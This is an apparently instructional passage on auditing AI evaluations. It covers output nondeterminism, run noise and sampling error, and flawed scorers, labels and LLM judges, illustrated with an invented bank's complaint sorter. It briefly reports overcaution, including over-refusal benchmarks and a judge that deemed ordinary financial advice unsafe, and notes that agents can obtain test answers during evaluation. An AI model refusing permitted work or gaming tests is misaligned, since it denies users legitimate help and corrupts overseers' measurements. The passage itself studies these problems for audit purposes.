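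The other common control is a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Two runs with the same seed should make the same draws even at a high temperature.

Neither setting removes differences caused by rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Suppliers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides up the sums. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that batch sizes change with server load and that this is the main reason identical requests get different answers. The bank's result can therefore depend on how busy its supplier is. The rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost tied, but one different token can change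 everything the model writes after it.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on probabilities across several chip types, batch sizes and models. Models were less sensitive if their probabilities were close to 0 or 1, or if they gave shorter answers, which exposed fewer tokens to the variation. A classifier that returns only a category name should therefore vary less between runs than one that writes out its reasoning first.

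*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that produces exactly the same output whatever the batch size. A bank would usually have to run the model on its own servers to use this software. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI offers customers of its hosted models only its "best effort" to repeat an output. The guide's demonstration sent one request five times with the same seed and a temperature of zero. The five requests produced four different texts, even though the "system fingerprint", which identifies the model and server configuration, was the same each time. OpenAI has since archived the guide, but Microsoft also warns that outputs can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

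Customers cannot change the temperature on some newer models. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but silently ignores it.

Software between the customer and the model can have the same effect by accident. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) disclosed that the company's tools for building AI agents had been dropping a temperature setting of zero and using a default near 1. A bank could in good faith record "temperature 0" for a test that ran near 1, so an auditor should ask for the request that reached the supplier.

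The system itself can change over weeks or months. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that suppliers may put a new version of a model behind an old name. Some names are aliases. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", so a record of "gpt-5.6" alone doesn't permanently identify the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, which is a reason to record the provider too. After Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026, requests for it returned errors, so customers could no longer repeat a test of that model through Anthropic's platform.

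The tools and documents a system uses can change as well. In May 2026 Anthropic's web search tool began returning more detail from US company filings. A credit system that used the tool could have reached a different decision about the same borrower the next day, even if the model had not changed. The bank's sorter could also give different results between runs if it relied on a product list that staff regularly edit.

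| Source of variation | Does temperature zero remove it? | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Mostly, where the supplier supports seeds | Several runs, with the spread reported |
| Rounding that varies with batch size or hardware | No | No | Software whose results don't depend on the batch, on fixed hardware |
| Updates to the model or servers | No | No | A dated model version, and a fingerprint that reveals some changes |
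| Changes to tools or documents | No | No | Saved copies of what the tools returned |

### Run noise and sampling error

The bank's five runs catch 28.4 complaints on average, a recall of 71.0%. The squared differences from that average add up to 5.2. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.14 complaints, or 2.9 percentage points. This is the run noise, the amount by which the result typically varies when the bank repeats the same test on the same system.

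Sampling error comes from the choice of complaints, since another 40 might have been easier or harder. The usual standard error for a single run is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 40) = 7.2 percentage points

The 7.2-point figure already includes the variation between runs. In a single run, the system either catches a complaint or misses it, and the formula counts the resulting variation whether it comes from the difficulty of the complaint or from chance. An auditor who added 2.9 points to the 7.2 would count the variation between runs twice.

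Squared errors add up, so the auditor can separate the two parts. Subtracting the square of the run noise (8.1) from the square of the total (51.5) leaves 43.4, whose square root is 6.6 points. That part comes from the choice of complaints, and repeating the test does nothing to reduce it. With k runs on the same 40 complaints, the standard error of the average is

√(43.4 + 8.1 / k)

| Invented test | Requests to the system | Standard error |
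|---|---|---|
| 40 complaints, 1 run | 40 | 7.2 points |
| 40 complaints, 5 runs | 200 | 6.7 points |
| 40 complaints, 100 runs | 4,000 | 6.6 points |
| 200 complaints, 1 run | 200 | 3.2 points |

Using 200 requests to test new complaints gives far more information than using them to repeat old ones. The bank may still be tempted to repeat, because it would have to label about 10,000 messages to find 200 discrimination complaints, while another run costs almost nothing.

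A common mistake is to pool the runs and report 142 out of 200. The standard formula then gives a standard error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 6.7, because it treats the results as if the bank had tested 200 different complaints. The discrimination category fails either way, but the mistake could make an inconclusive category appear to pass or fail.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the run noise. If the system's errors on different complaints are independent, the 9 complaints it caught in some runs but missed in others imply run noise between 3.4 and 4.1 points, depending on how often it caught each one. Even if the run noise is 4.1 points, five runs would reduce the standard error only to about 6.2 points.

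The bank's policy is about complaints in general, so the standard errors in the table apply. For a claim about only these 40 complaints, the only uncertainty is variation between runs, which is 2.9 points for one run and 1.3 for the average of five. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance by Keller and colleagues, warns that the simple formula overstates the uncertainty of such a narrow claim.

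NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together, and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning problems, a group of AI models averaged about 83%, but they were more consistent on individual questions about simple tables than on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. The method can give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. An auditor of one system could probably learn most of what they need to know about its stability by counting the cases it always catches, sometimes catches and never catches.

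Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why that count is useful. Two systems can have the same accuracy even though one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The owner of the first can identify those tasks and work around them, which is much harder with the second. The bank's system has both problems. It fails on 8 complaints in every run, which the bank could study for a common cause, and on 9 others in only some runs.

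The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only slightly. The tests covered AI agents on a limited set of benchmarks, so a simple sorter may behave differently. The comment urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

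It is unclear how often published evaluations report repeated runs, but probably few do. According to Arawjo, only 16% of benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Two identical runs of a real screening task

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested repeatability on a task much like sorting complaints. Reviewers had to decide from titles and abstracts which of 1,131 records to read in full for a review of research on the social meaning of people's gaze. A lead reviewer screened all the records, and four trained student assistants divided the same records between them. Language models then screened the full set seven times, including two runs of ChatGPT 5.4 with the same instructions and the same files of about 100 records each.

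The two ChatGPT runs agreed on 1,037 records, or 91.7%. Of the 316 records that the lead reviewer later judged eligible after reading the full text, the first run kept 261 (82.6% recall) and the second kept 262 (82.9%). These nearly identical totals make the system look more repeatable than it was, because they don't show the records on which the runs disagreed.

| | Second run kept the record | Second run dropped it |
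|---|---|---|
| First run kept the record | 247 eligible records | 14 |
| First run dropped it | 15 | 40 |

But 29 eligible records had different outcomes in the two runs. These changes almost cancelled out, so the near-identical totals didn't reveal them. In a real review, a dropped record may never get a full reading. Overall agreement also shows little about how many important cases change, because most of the agreement can come from cases that hardly matter. Figalová and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the number and characteristics of the cases that change, including those with serious consequences. The bank would therefore count changes separately for discrimination and vulnerable customers, as well as reporting one agreement figure for all 2,000 messages.

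The study's figure of 29 may be an undercount. The reviewers read a record's full text only if at least one of four screenings had kept it. Those four included the first ChatGPT run but not the second, so the reviewers could have missed eligible records that only the second run kept. The researchers also used the public web interface and could not rule out that the supplier had changed something between the runs. Two runs are too few to estimate how much recall usually varies.

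An auditor repeating a test should also note how the researchers submitted the records. When they gave ChatGPT all 1,131 records in one file, its recall was only 66.8%. An auditor who groups the bank's messages differently may in effect be testing another system, although the study was not designed to prove that the larger file caused the drop in recall.

### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

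Language models that judge other models' outputs can also vary between runs. Shergadwala (2026) studied this in *The Stability Trap* with two invented human-resources tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four models each wrote a text for each of 80 artificial employee profiles, 320 in total. The same four models then judged every text against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed under 200 words or had a constructive tone. Each judge assessed each text 90 times at a temperature of zero and gave a reason for every answer.

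The verdicts hardly changed between repeated runs, with average agreement ranging from 99.3% to 99.99% across the four sets of questions. Earlier work by Atil and colleagues, which Shergadwala cites, found much more variation. Accuracy in that work varied by up to 15% between runs set up to be as repeatable as possible. Yes-or-no questions about short texts may leave less room for change.

The reasons changed far more. Shergadwala grouped similar reasons and measured the share of runs in the largest group. For the 200-word limit, that share was only 19%, because a judge would count 185 words in one run and 192 in another and answer "yes" both times. The share was between 35% and 83% for questions about tone and style, and above 90% when the judge only had to find specific items, such as named skills, in the text.

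Shergadwala calls this a trap because steady verdicts can make a judge look sounder than it is. But the 19% figure probably overstates the danger, because the grouping method treated explanations citing 155 and 156 words as different reasons, even though a text of about 190 words passes a 200-word limit with either count. The study measured consistency and did not check whether the verdicts were right. Still, an auditor should be wary of quoting a model judge's explanation as evidence, since the next run may produce a different one. Shergadwala's advice to count words with ordinary code and keep model judges for questions of meaning is inexpensive and easy to follow.

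### What an auditor can repeat

An auditor of the invented bank might find a discrimination complaint that the system sent to the service team in March, submit it again, and see it go to the right team. The March log is still the evidence of what happened to that customer, while the new run is evidence of how the system tends to behave now. The different result doesn't show that the log is wrong or that anyone has fixed a fault. The auditor can therefore use repeated runs only to test a claim about a rate, such as recall of at least 90%, or a limit on instability, such as no more than 5% of discrimination complaints changing outcome in five runs. The bank would fail that second limit, because 9 of its 40 discrimination complaints (22.5%) changed outcome.

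The auditor also needs to know how far a repeated result can differ before it becomes suspicious. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 times the run noise, or about 4 points at the bank. A gap of up to about 8 points, or 3 complaints, is therefore unremarkable on the same 40 messages. An auditor who caught 26 where the bank reported 28 would have no reason to doubt the bank, but 20 would need an explanation. If the auditor draws 40 new complaints, sampling error raises the allowance to about 20 points, so the new result is a very weak check on the bank's figure.

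"Recall" can refer to several different figures once there is more than one run:

| Measure | Invented bank | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall over five runs | 71.0% | The share of complaints that reach the right team over time |
| Recall in the worst run | 67.5% | A cautious estimate for a risk assessment |
| Share that the system catches in every run | 57.5% | Whether each customer can rely on the result |
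| Share that the system catches at least once | 80.0% | The most that combining the five runs could achieve |

The bank's policy most naturally refers to average recall, because each customer's complaint normally goes through the system once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Either can be right, but the bank should state its choice in the policy, along with the number of runs. As runs are added, the worst result and the share of complaints caught in every run can only stay the same or fall. If the system has a 90% chance of catching a particular complaint in each run, it has a 59% chance of catching it in all five runs and a 12% chance in all twenty.

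Fixing the number of runs in advance also stops the bank from choosing whichever run suits it. Under the exact interval method, the result for vulnerable customers was inconclusive at 136 out of 160, and one more miss would have made it a failure. A rerun could easily change the score by one message. The auditor should therefore insist on the average of all planned runs and check the supplier's usage records for any other runs.

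### Disagreement as a reason to involve a person

When several runs give different results for a complaint, it is probably a borderline case for the system, so the bank could send it to a member of staff. If staff correctly sorted all 9 discrimination complaints whose results changed, recall would rise from 71% to 80%. The bank would need several runs to find these complaints. If the system catches a complaint 60% of the time, its results will differ in 48% of pairs of runs, but in 91% of sets of five.

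The results from Figalová and colleagues support the idea. Of the 94 records on which the two ChatGPT runs disagreed, 29 (31%) were eligible. Of the 583 that both runs dropped, 40 (about 7%) were known to be eligible. A person with limited time would find far more eligible records by reading the disagreements first.

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes a version in which several different models each judge whether an AI system's answer complies with rules such as the EU AI Act. When their scores differ by more than a set amount, a person decides. Dussert treats the disagreement as a sign that the rule may be unclear in that case. That is plausible, but Dussert has left testing this part of the system for later, and judges can also disagree because some are bad at the task.

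No such scheme flags errors that repeat in every run. The bank's system misses 8 discrimination complaints every time, so staff would never see them and recall could not rise above 80%, still well short of the policy. In the gaze study, the first ChatGPT run dropped 55 eligible records, and the second recovered only 15 of them. Shergadwala makes the same point about model judges, noting that a judge that is wrong every time can bypass human review entirely, whereas an inconsistent one at least attracts attention.

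A bank can even reduce the disagreement between runs without improving the system. Setting the temperature to zero would make the system give the same answer each time for many of the 9 complaints whose answers changed, but some of those answers would be wrong. Fewer complaints would then go to staff.

A second opinion from a different source finds more of the errors that repeated runs share. In the gaze study, the lead reviewer and the student team together kept 310 of the 316 eligible records, while the two ChatGPT runs together kept 276. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because both human screenings helped decide which records got a full reading. The human pair also kept more records for full reading, 647 against 548. For the bank, the practical answer is to send staff the messages on which runs disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Only the random sample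 could reveal the 8 complaints the system always misses.

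## Whether the test and its scoring measure what is claimed

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Repeated runs cannot reveal a fault in the scorer or the reference labels, because every run has the same fault. To find such faults, an auditor has to work backwards from the score through the metric, the scorer, the labels and the test items to the property that management claims. A fault at any of these steps weakens construct validity.

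The table gives a hypothetical fault at each step for the invented bank. The bank's report would look normal every time.

| Step | Hypothetical fault | Reported figure | Figure without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | In 60 of the 108 errors the system names no category, and the evaluator leaves those messages out | 97.5% correct overall | 94.6% |
| Scorer | The system answers "vulnerable customer" ten times, and the scorer accepts only "vulnerable customers" | 85.0% recall for vulnerable customers | 91.3% |
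| Reference label | Staff label ten discrimination complaints as service, and the system makes the same mistake on nine of them | 70.0% recall for discrimination | 58.0% |
| Test item | Ten of the 40 discrimination complaints also appear as examples in the system's instructions, and the system catches all ten | 70.0% recall for discrimination | 60.0% on the other 30 |
| Property | Every test message came through the website, but the claim also covers letters and phone calls | 94.6% correct overall | Unknown |

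### One metric name, several calculations

Two benchmarks can report a "safety score" but measure different things. Solanke recorded the definition of each metric in the catalogue of AI safety benchmarks and found the same few names used for different calculations.

| Name | In one benchmark | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct short answers to factual questions (SimpleQA) | Compliance with explicit rules (RuLES) |
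| F1, which combines precision and recall | An average over categories of content (GuardEval) | A score for individual claims in a text (MiniCheck) |
| Safety score | Whether the model leaks forbidden information (NESSiE) | A weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmful requests (SafetyPrompts) | Refusals of safe requests (OR-Bench) |

A high refusal rate counts as a good result in SafetyPrompts but a bad one in OR-Bench. Benchmarks also differ in how they calculate attack success rates. Some count every successful attack, while others count each attack strategy once or grade the harm.

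The choice of metric can also change the conclusion about a single model. NESSiE pairs a case where the model should withhold information with a case where it should provide it. A model that correctly withholds information in 90% of pairs and correctly provides it in 90% could get both cases right in as few as 80%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on withholding but 0% on getting both cases right.

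Solanke gives examples but doesn't count how many of the catalogue's metrics clash in this way, so it's unclear how common the problem is. An auditor can avoid it by asking for the formula and the numerator and denominator counts.

### A scorer that could not read the answers

TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran it on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote its answers as free text, and pattern-matching code searched each one for the option the model had chosen. The code found no option in 56% of the answers and marked those answers wrong.

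The model therefore could not have scored above 44%, even if every answer the code could read was right. Someone who saw only the score would have blamed the model. The fault also spoiled the researchers' measurement of how much the score changed when they reformatted the questions. Reformatting changed the style of the answers, which changed how many the code could read, so part of the measured change came from the code.

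They then switched to comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, which produces a usable answer every time. The new score was 48.5%. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the form of the questions also changed, but the new one is higher than any score the old method could have produced.

An auditor can catch this fault by asking what share of outputs the scorer could not parse and how it handled them. Reading 30 of the answers marked wrong would probably have been enough to find it here.

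### "Auditing the Audit" in full

The TruthfulQA case comes from a larger self-examination that Li and colleagues published in July 2026. They were checking benchmarks with a common method, which is to edit test items and check whether the score changes only when it should. Rewording a question should not change a model's answer, but reversing the question's meaning usually should. They divided the effect of the meaning-changing edits by the effect of the surface edits, so a ratio well above 1 would suggest that the model responds more to content than to form.

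They applied this to Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion parameters each) on five safety benchmarks, using 200 items from each. While doing so, they repeatedly found faults in their own code, which they sorted into five failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happened | What a reader might have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that do nothing | Changes to the labels of answer options never reached the scorer's prompt on two benchmarks | Formatting does not affect the model |
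| Text matching that misses answers | The code read 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers | The model often repeats falsehoods |
| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's method | On CrowS-Pairs, a test of preference for stereotypes, the code treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer and gave Mistral 0.99 | The model is almost perfectly fair, when it nearly always preferred the stereotype |
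| Broken pairing | The uncertainty calculation separated original items from their edited versions | The error bar is sound |
| A metric that does not suit the benchmark | On BBQ, a test of social bias, swapping demographic groups never changed Qwen's answers | The benchmark is broken, when a fair model should behave this way |

The testing departed from the benchmark's method in two other ways. One version of TruthfulQA listed the correct answers first, and Qwen scored 100% on an early run, probably in part because it tended to pick options near the top of the list. On ToxiGen, a test of detecting toxic text, the code looked for the words it needed among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. They usually weren't there, so the code defaulted to the most common answer. The researchers had introduced this bug while repairing the edits that did nothing.

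Their response was a gate of six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed:

1. Fewer than 20% of the edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and any text-matching scorer can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The score on the unedited items beats a trivial strategy, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. Surface edits move the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
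4. The uncertainty calculation keeps each item together with its edited versions.
5. The report states whether a good model should change its answers under the meaning-changing edits.
6. Every repair to the scoring comes with an inspection of the outputs and a test that would have caught the bug.

Li and colleagues classed none of their ten pairs of model and benchmark as confirmatory. Three were ineligible because the method didn't suit them. Three had scorers that nobody had validated against a reference or human labels. Two failed a numerical check, including Qwen on BBQ, whose score of 34.0% was hardly better than guessing among three options. The other two, both on TruthfulQA, passed the checks in force and were classed as exploratory.

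No pair could have reached the top grade, however good its results, because checks 5 and 6 were only proposals at the time. Li and colleagues state that there are no confirmatory pairs "by construction". The lack of confirmatory pairs is therefore not evidence that the five benchmarks are bad. The thresholds are also engineering choices, and 0.02 is well below two standard errors for 200 items, which is roughly 0.07.

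The better evidence is that seven of the ten pairs changed verdict when the researchers repaired their code. An auditor can't use their work to estimate how often such faults occur, because it covers one team and two small models, and the researchers deliberately counted only faults that were invisible in the reported numbers. But it does show that competent people can produce publishable numbers from broken scoring, and can break the scoring again while repairing it.

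Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a log of the errors they found. Each entry would give an identifier, the date and method of discovery, the results affected, how the error looked in the reported numbers, and whether an earlier repair introduced it. It would also describe the fix and its test, the change in the score, and anything that remains unfixed. An auditor should be more comfortable with a team that has such a log than with one that reports no errors.

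### Fifteen failure modes in cybersecurity benchmarks

A larger audit suggests that these problems are not limited to one team. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them. They identified 15 failure modes in the data, prompts, model runs, scoring and averaging, then checked each benchmark for all 15. In those 120 checks they found 34 problems, with at least two in every benchmark.

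One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scorer treated the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because a few letters happened to match. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

In another case, the model Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's knowledge, since the model scored 70.9% once the researchers standardised the prompts and scoring.

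These are extreme cases. Where two ways of extracting the answer gave different scores, the median difference was only 1.3 percentage points, so most scores may be roughly right. But an auditor who would question a score of 0.3% or 100.0% might see nothing unusual in a score that is wrong by 15 points.

Standardisation also changed the rankings. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the cybersecurity part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A company that had bought one of them because of its rank might have been relying on an effect of the benchmark's scoring method.

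The standardised version involves judgement too, since it uses a language model to extract and mark answers, and Berriche and colleagues don't present it as the one correct method. Their most useful finding for auditors may be that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they needed to rerun the benchmarks. An auditor should ask for the code and the raw outputs. With the raw outputs, the auditor can apply a different scoring rule without running the model again.

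### Language models as scorers

If the invented bank also used a language model to draft replies to complaints, it might have a second model, known as a judge, decide whether each reply was acceptable.

The usual defence of an LLM judge is that it agrees with people, but the level of agreement depends heavily on what counts as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

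Agreement also has the same weakness as the share of correct answers. If 2% of the bank's draft replies are unacceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with staff 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0. A perfect judge gets 1.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the judge chooses the better of two answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because with two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out items that people had called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. It is still worth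 asking for both figures and the counts behind them.

The counts matter because a judge often errs in one direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, people and a judge both labelled 500 responses.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

People and the judge agreed on 90.8% of the responses, with a respectable kappa of 0.81. But people labeled 37.2% of the responses unsafe, while the judge labeled 45.2% unsafe. The gap would be wider for a safer system. If only 5% of responses were truly unsafe and the judge kept the same error rates, it would label about 18% unsafe.

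### What sways a judge

Norman and colleagues tested whether judges favour an answer because of its position. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position in 62.5% of comparisons, whereas an unbiased judge would do so in 50%. It was also highly consistent when it repeated its judgements, so checking consistency across runs would not have revealed the bias. An auditor can easily test for this bias by swapping the order of the answers.

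Earlier research found that judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of the 21 judges, though they used only one kind of comparison and one set of instructions. Arawjo uses a constructed example to show how the bias, where it exists, could lead to a wrong conclusion. A student tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves a system's answers. The judge rewards length and plain answers are shorter, so its scores show no difference, even though they agree closely with human scores. Correcting the scores with human labels for a random sample shows that the instruction helps.

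Judges may also apply a different rule from the one in their instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models in five languages and found that they mostly applied their default standard of safety, even when told to use another definition. This matters in an audit because the criteria are often the organisation's own policy, and scores from a judge that doesn't apply that policy don't measure compliance with it.

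LLM judges seem to be weak at scoring the safety of financial advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on responses about violence and similar harms, and about regulated areas such as finance. The judges were more reliable on violence. On the regulated topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe on the ground that an AI should not give such advice, while other judges rated similar responses safe. The study had no human labels to compare against, so it can't show which judge was right. The disagreement would be hard to call a scoring error anyway, because the judges applied different meanings of "safe".

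### The human-checked sample to request

An auditor who receives scores from a model judge should ask for a sample of items that people have also marked. With it, the auditor can correct the score. Suppose the judge flags a share p of all answers. It correctly flags a share r of the answers that deserve it, and correctly leaves alone a share s of the others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from epidemiology:

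corrected share = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For the judge in *SARSteer*, r is 183 / 186, or 98.4%, and s is 271 / 314, or 86.3%. The formula converts the judge's 45.2% back to 37.2%.

The sample has to be fairly large, because errors in r and s carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give a case where about 200 human-checked answers are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The judge there has an r of 90% and an s of 70%, and flags 30% of answers. But with those figures the corrected share is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero, so it is unusually narrow. If the same judge flagged 70% of answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies a sample of about 540, split evenly between answers that deserve a flag and answers that don't. A more accurate judge would need a smaller sample.

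The sample should come from the audited system's own outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as r + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. Using error rates measured on a different model could make the worse of two models appear better. A supplier's assurance that its judge is "validated" is therefore weak evidence that the judge scores the bank's replies accurately.

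Random selection also matters, because a sample of easy items makes the judge look more accurate than it is. People should mark the items without seeing the judge's verdict, as they did for *SARSteer*. More than one person should mark each item, so that the auditor can see how often people disagree. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a good example. Five experts marked 135 items, and on one measure the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.77, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 among the experts themselves.

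The auditor needs results for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual judges and criteria.

### Wrong labels and faulty tasks

Even a perfect scorer gives wrong marks if the reference labels are wrong. One way to find suspect labels is to look for questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the label. Berriche and colleagues found 1,140 such questions and used an automated checker that searched authoritative sources to examine 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and cleared 653 labels. Because these questions were selected as suspect, 23.8% is not the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

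Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, applied the same idea to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the reference answer. The researchers call these questions candidates for benchmark errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option at least 64% of the time. An early version of the researchers' code had filled in some model answers from the reference labels, which hid most of the conflicts. Fixing it multiplied the number of flagged questions by eleven.

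This method cannot find wrong labels when the system made the same mistake, as with the nine discrimination complaints in the invented bank's opening table that both staff and the system labeled as service. To find those, an auditor needs new labels for a random sample.

Language models can also search whole benchmarks for faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads a task's instructions, software environment, answer and scoring code, and reports contradictions. The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety, where scoring is harder.

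To test the tool, the researchers compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had made independently. The repairs covered 21 issues. The tool found 14 exactly (66.7%) and three in part, and it missed four. People also checked 56 of its major findings from other benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct. The 25.7% is therefore a rough figure, which false alarms raise and missed faults lower.

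Pooling several models catches more issues. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, compared a similar tool's findings with 24 issues that experts had found in 50 biology tasks. The best single model found 13 exactly (54.2%). Five models together found 20 (83.3%), or 23 if partial matches are counted. All five missed an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio". The models also found an issue the experts had not marked, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples from the data.

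The five-model audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings for someone to read, many of them duplicates or matters of taste. An auditor could use such a tool to decide where to look, but a lack of findings about a task is poor evidence that the task is sound.

### Test items the system has already seen

Leakage occurs when test items or their answers reach the system before or during the test. Internet text used to train a model may include a public benchmark and its answers. The model's score then partly reflects memorization, which an auditor cannot detect from the test log.

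SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, has leakage and scoring faults. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding of 32.7% "solution leakage" in the benchmark. OpenAI helped produce a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, but announced in February 2026 that it would stop using that version to measure the most capable models. Tu and colleagues give contamination and faulty scoring as reasons for such moves away from "verified" benchmarks.

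Some benchmarks continually add new questions so that models cannot have seen them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks as Software* that this does not fix tasks that break after release. Systems that act on their own can also obtain answers during a test, which is a bigger concern in audits of frontier developers.

A bank's complaints are private, so its model supplier has probably never seen them. The test messages are more likely to leak into the system inside the bank, which can happen without any dishonesty. Engineers can adjust the system's instructions until the errors on the test messages go away, or paste a few of the messages into the instructions as examples. The auditor should compare the instructions with the test set, ask who had access to it, and then test the system on messages that arrived after its last change.

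Suppose the invented bank's system sorts 270 of 300 such messages correctly, or 90.0%. That is 4.6 points below its test score, or about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Leakage could plausibly explain the gap, but so could a change in the mix of complaints. The auditor should compare recall within the larger categories before concluding that leakage is the cause.

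### From a public benchmark to an organisation's own cases

A public benchmark can be free of errors and leakage and still test something other than what is claimed. Four of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues examined consist almost entirely of questions that test recall of facts. A high score on those four is weak evidence that a model can analyse an attack. Degtiarev and colleagues ran MMStar with the images removed, and on 20.2% of the questions the models did as well as before. Chance would account for 17.0%, so the excess is small, but MMStar's makers had selected the questions because answering them required the image.

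The test cases may also differ from those in actual use. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks were in English only and that 137 had code repositories that were no longer maintained. A bank with many Polish-speaking customers would learn little from most of these benchmarks about how a system performs for them. Results don't transfer reliably between public benchmarks either. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on another benchmark.

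The gap would probably be wide for the invented bank. Suppose its supplier quotes a score of 97% on a public set of customer-service messages. Each of those messages might be a single sentence with one request, while the bank's customers write several paragraphs about a fee, a rude employee and a bereavement. The public set would either have no category for vulnerable customers or define it differently from the bank.

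An auditor can measure the gap by running the system on the bank's own messages, with enough messages in each category. A public benchmark is useful to the bank mainly for deciding which models to test.

### Whether a flawed test can support a narrow claim

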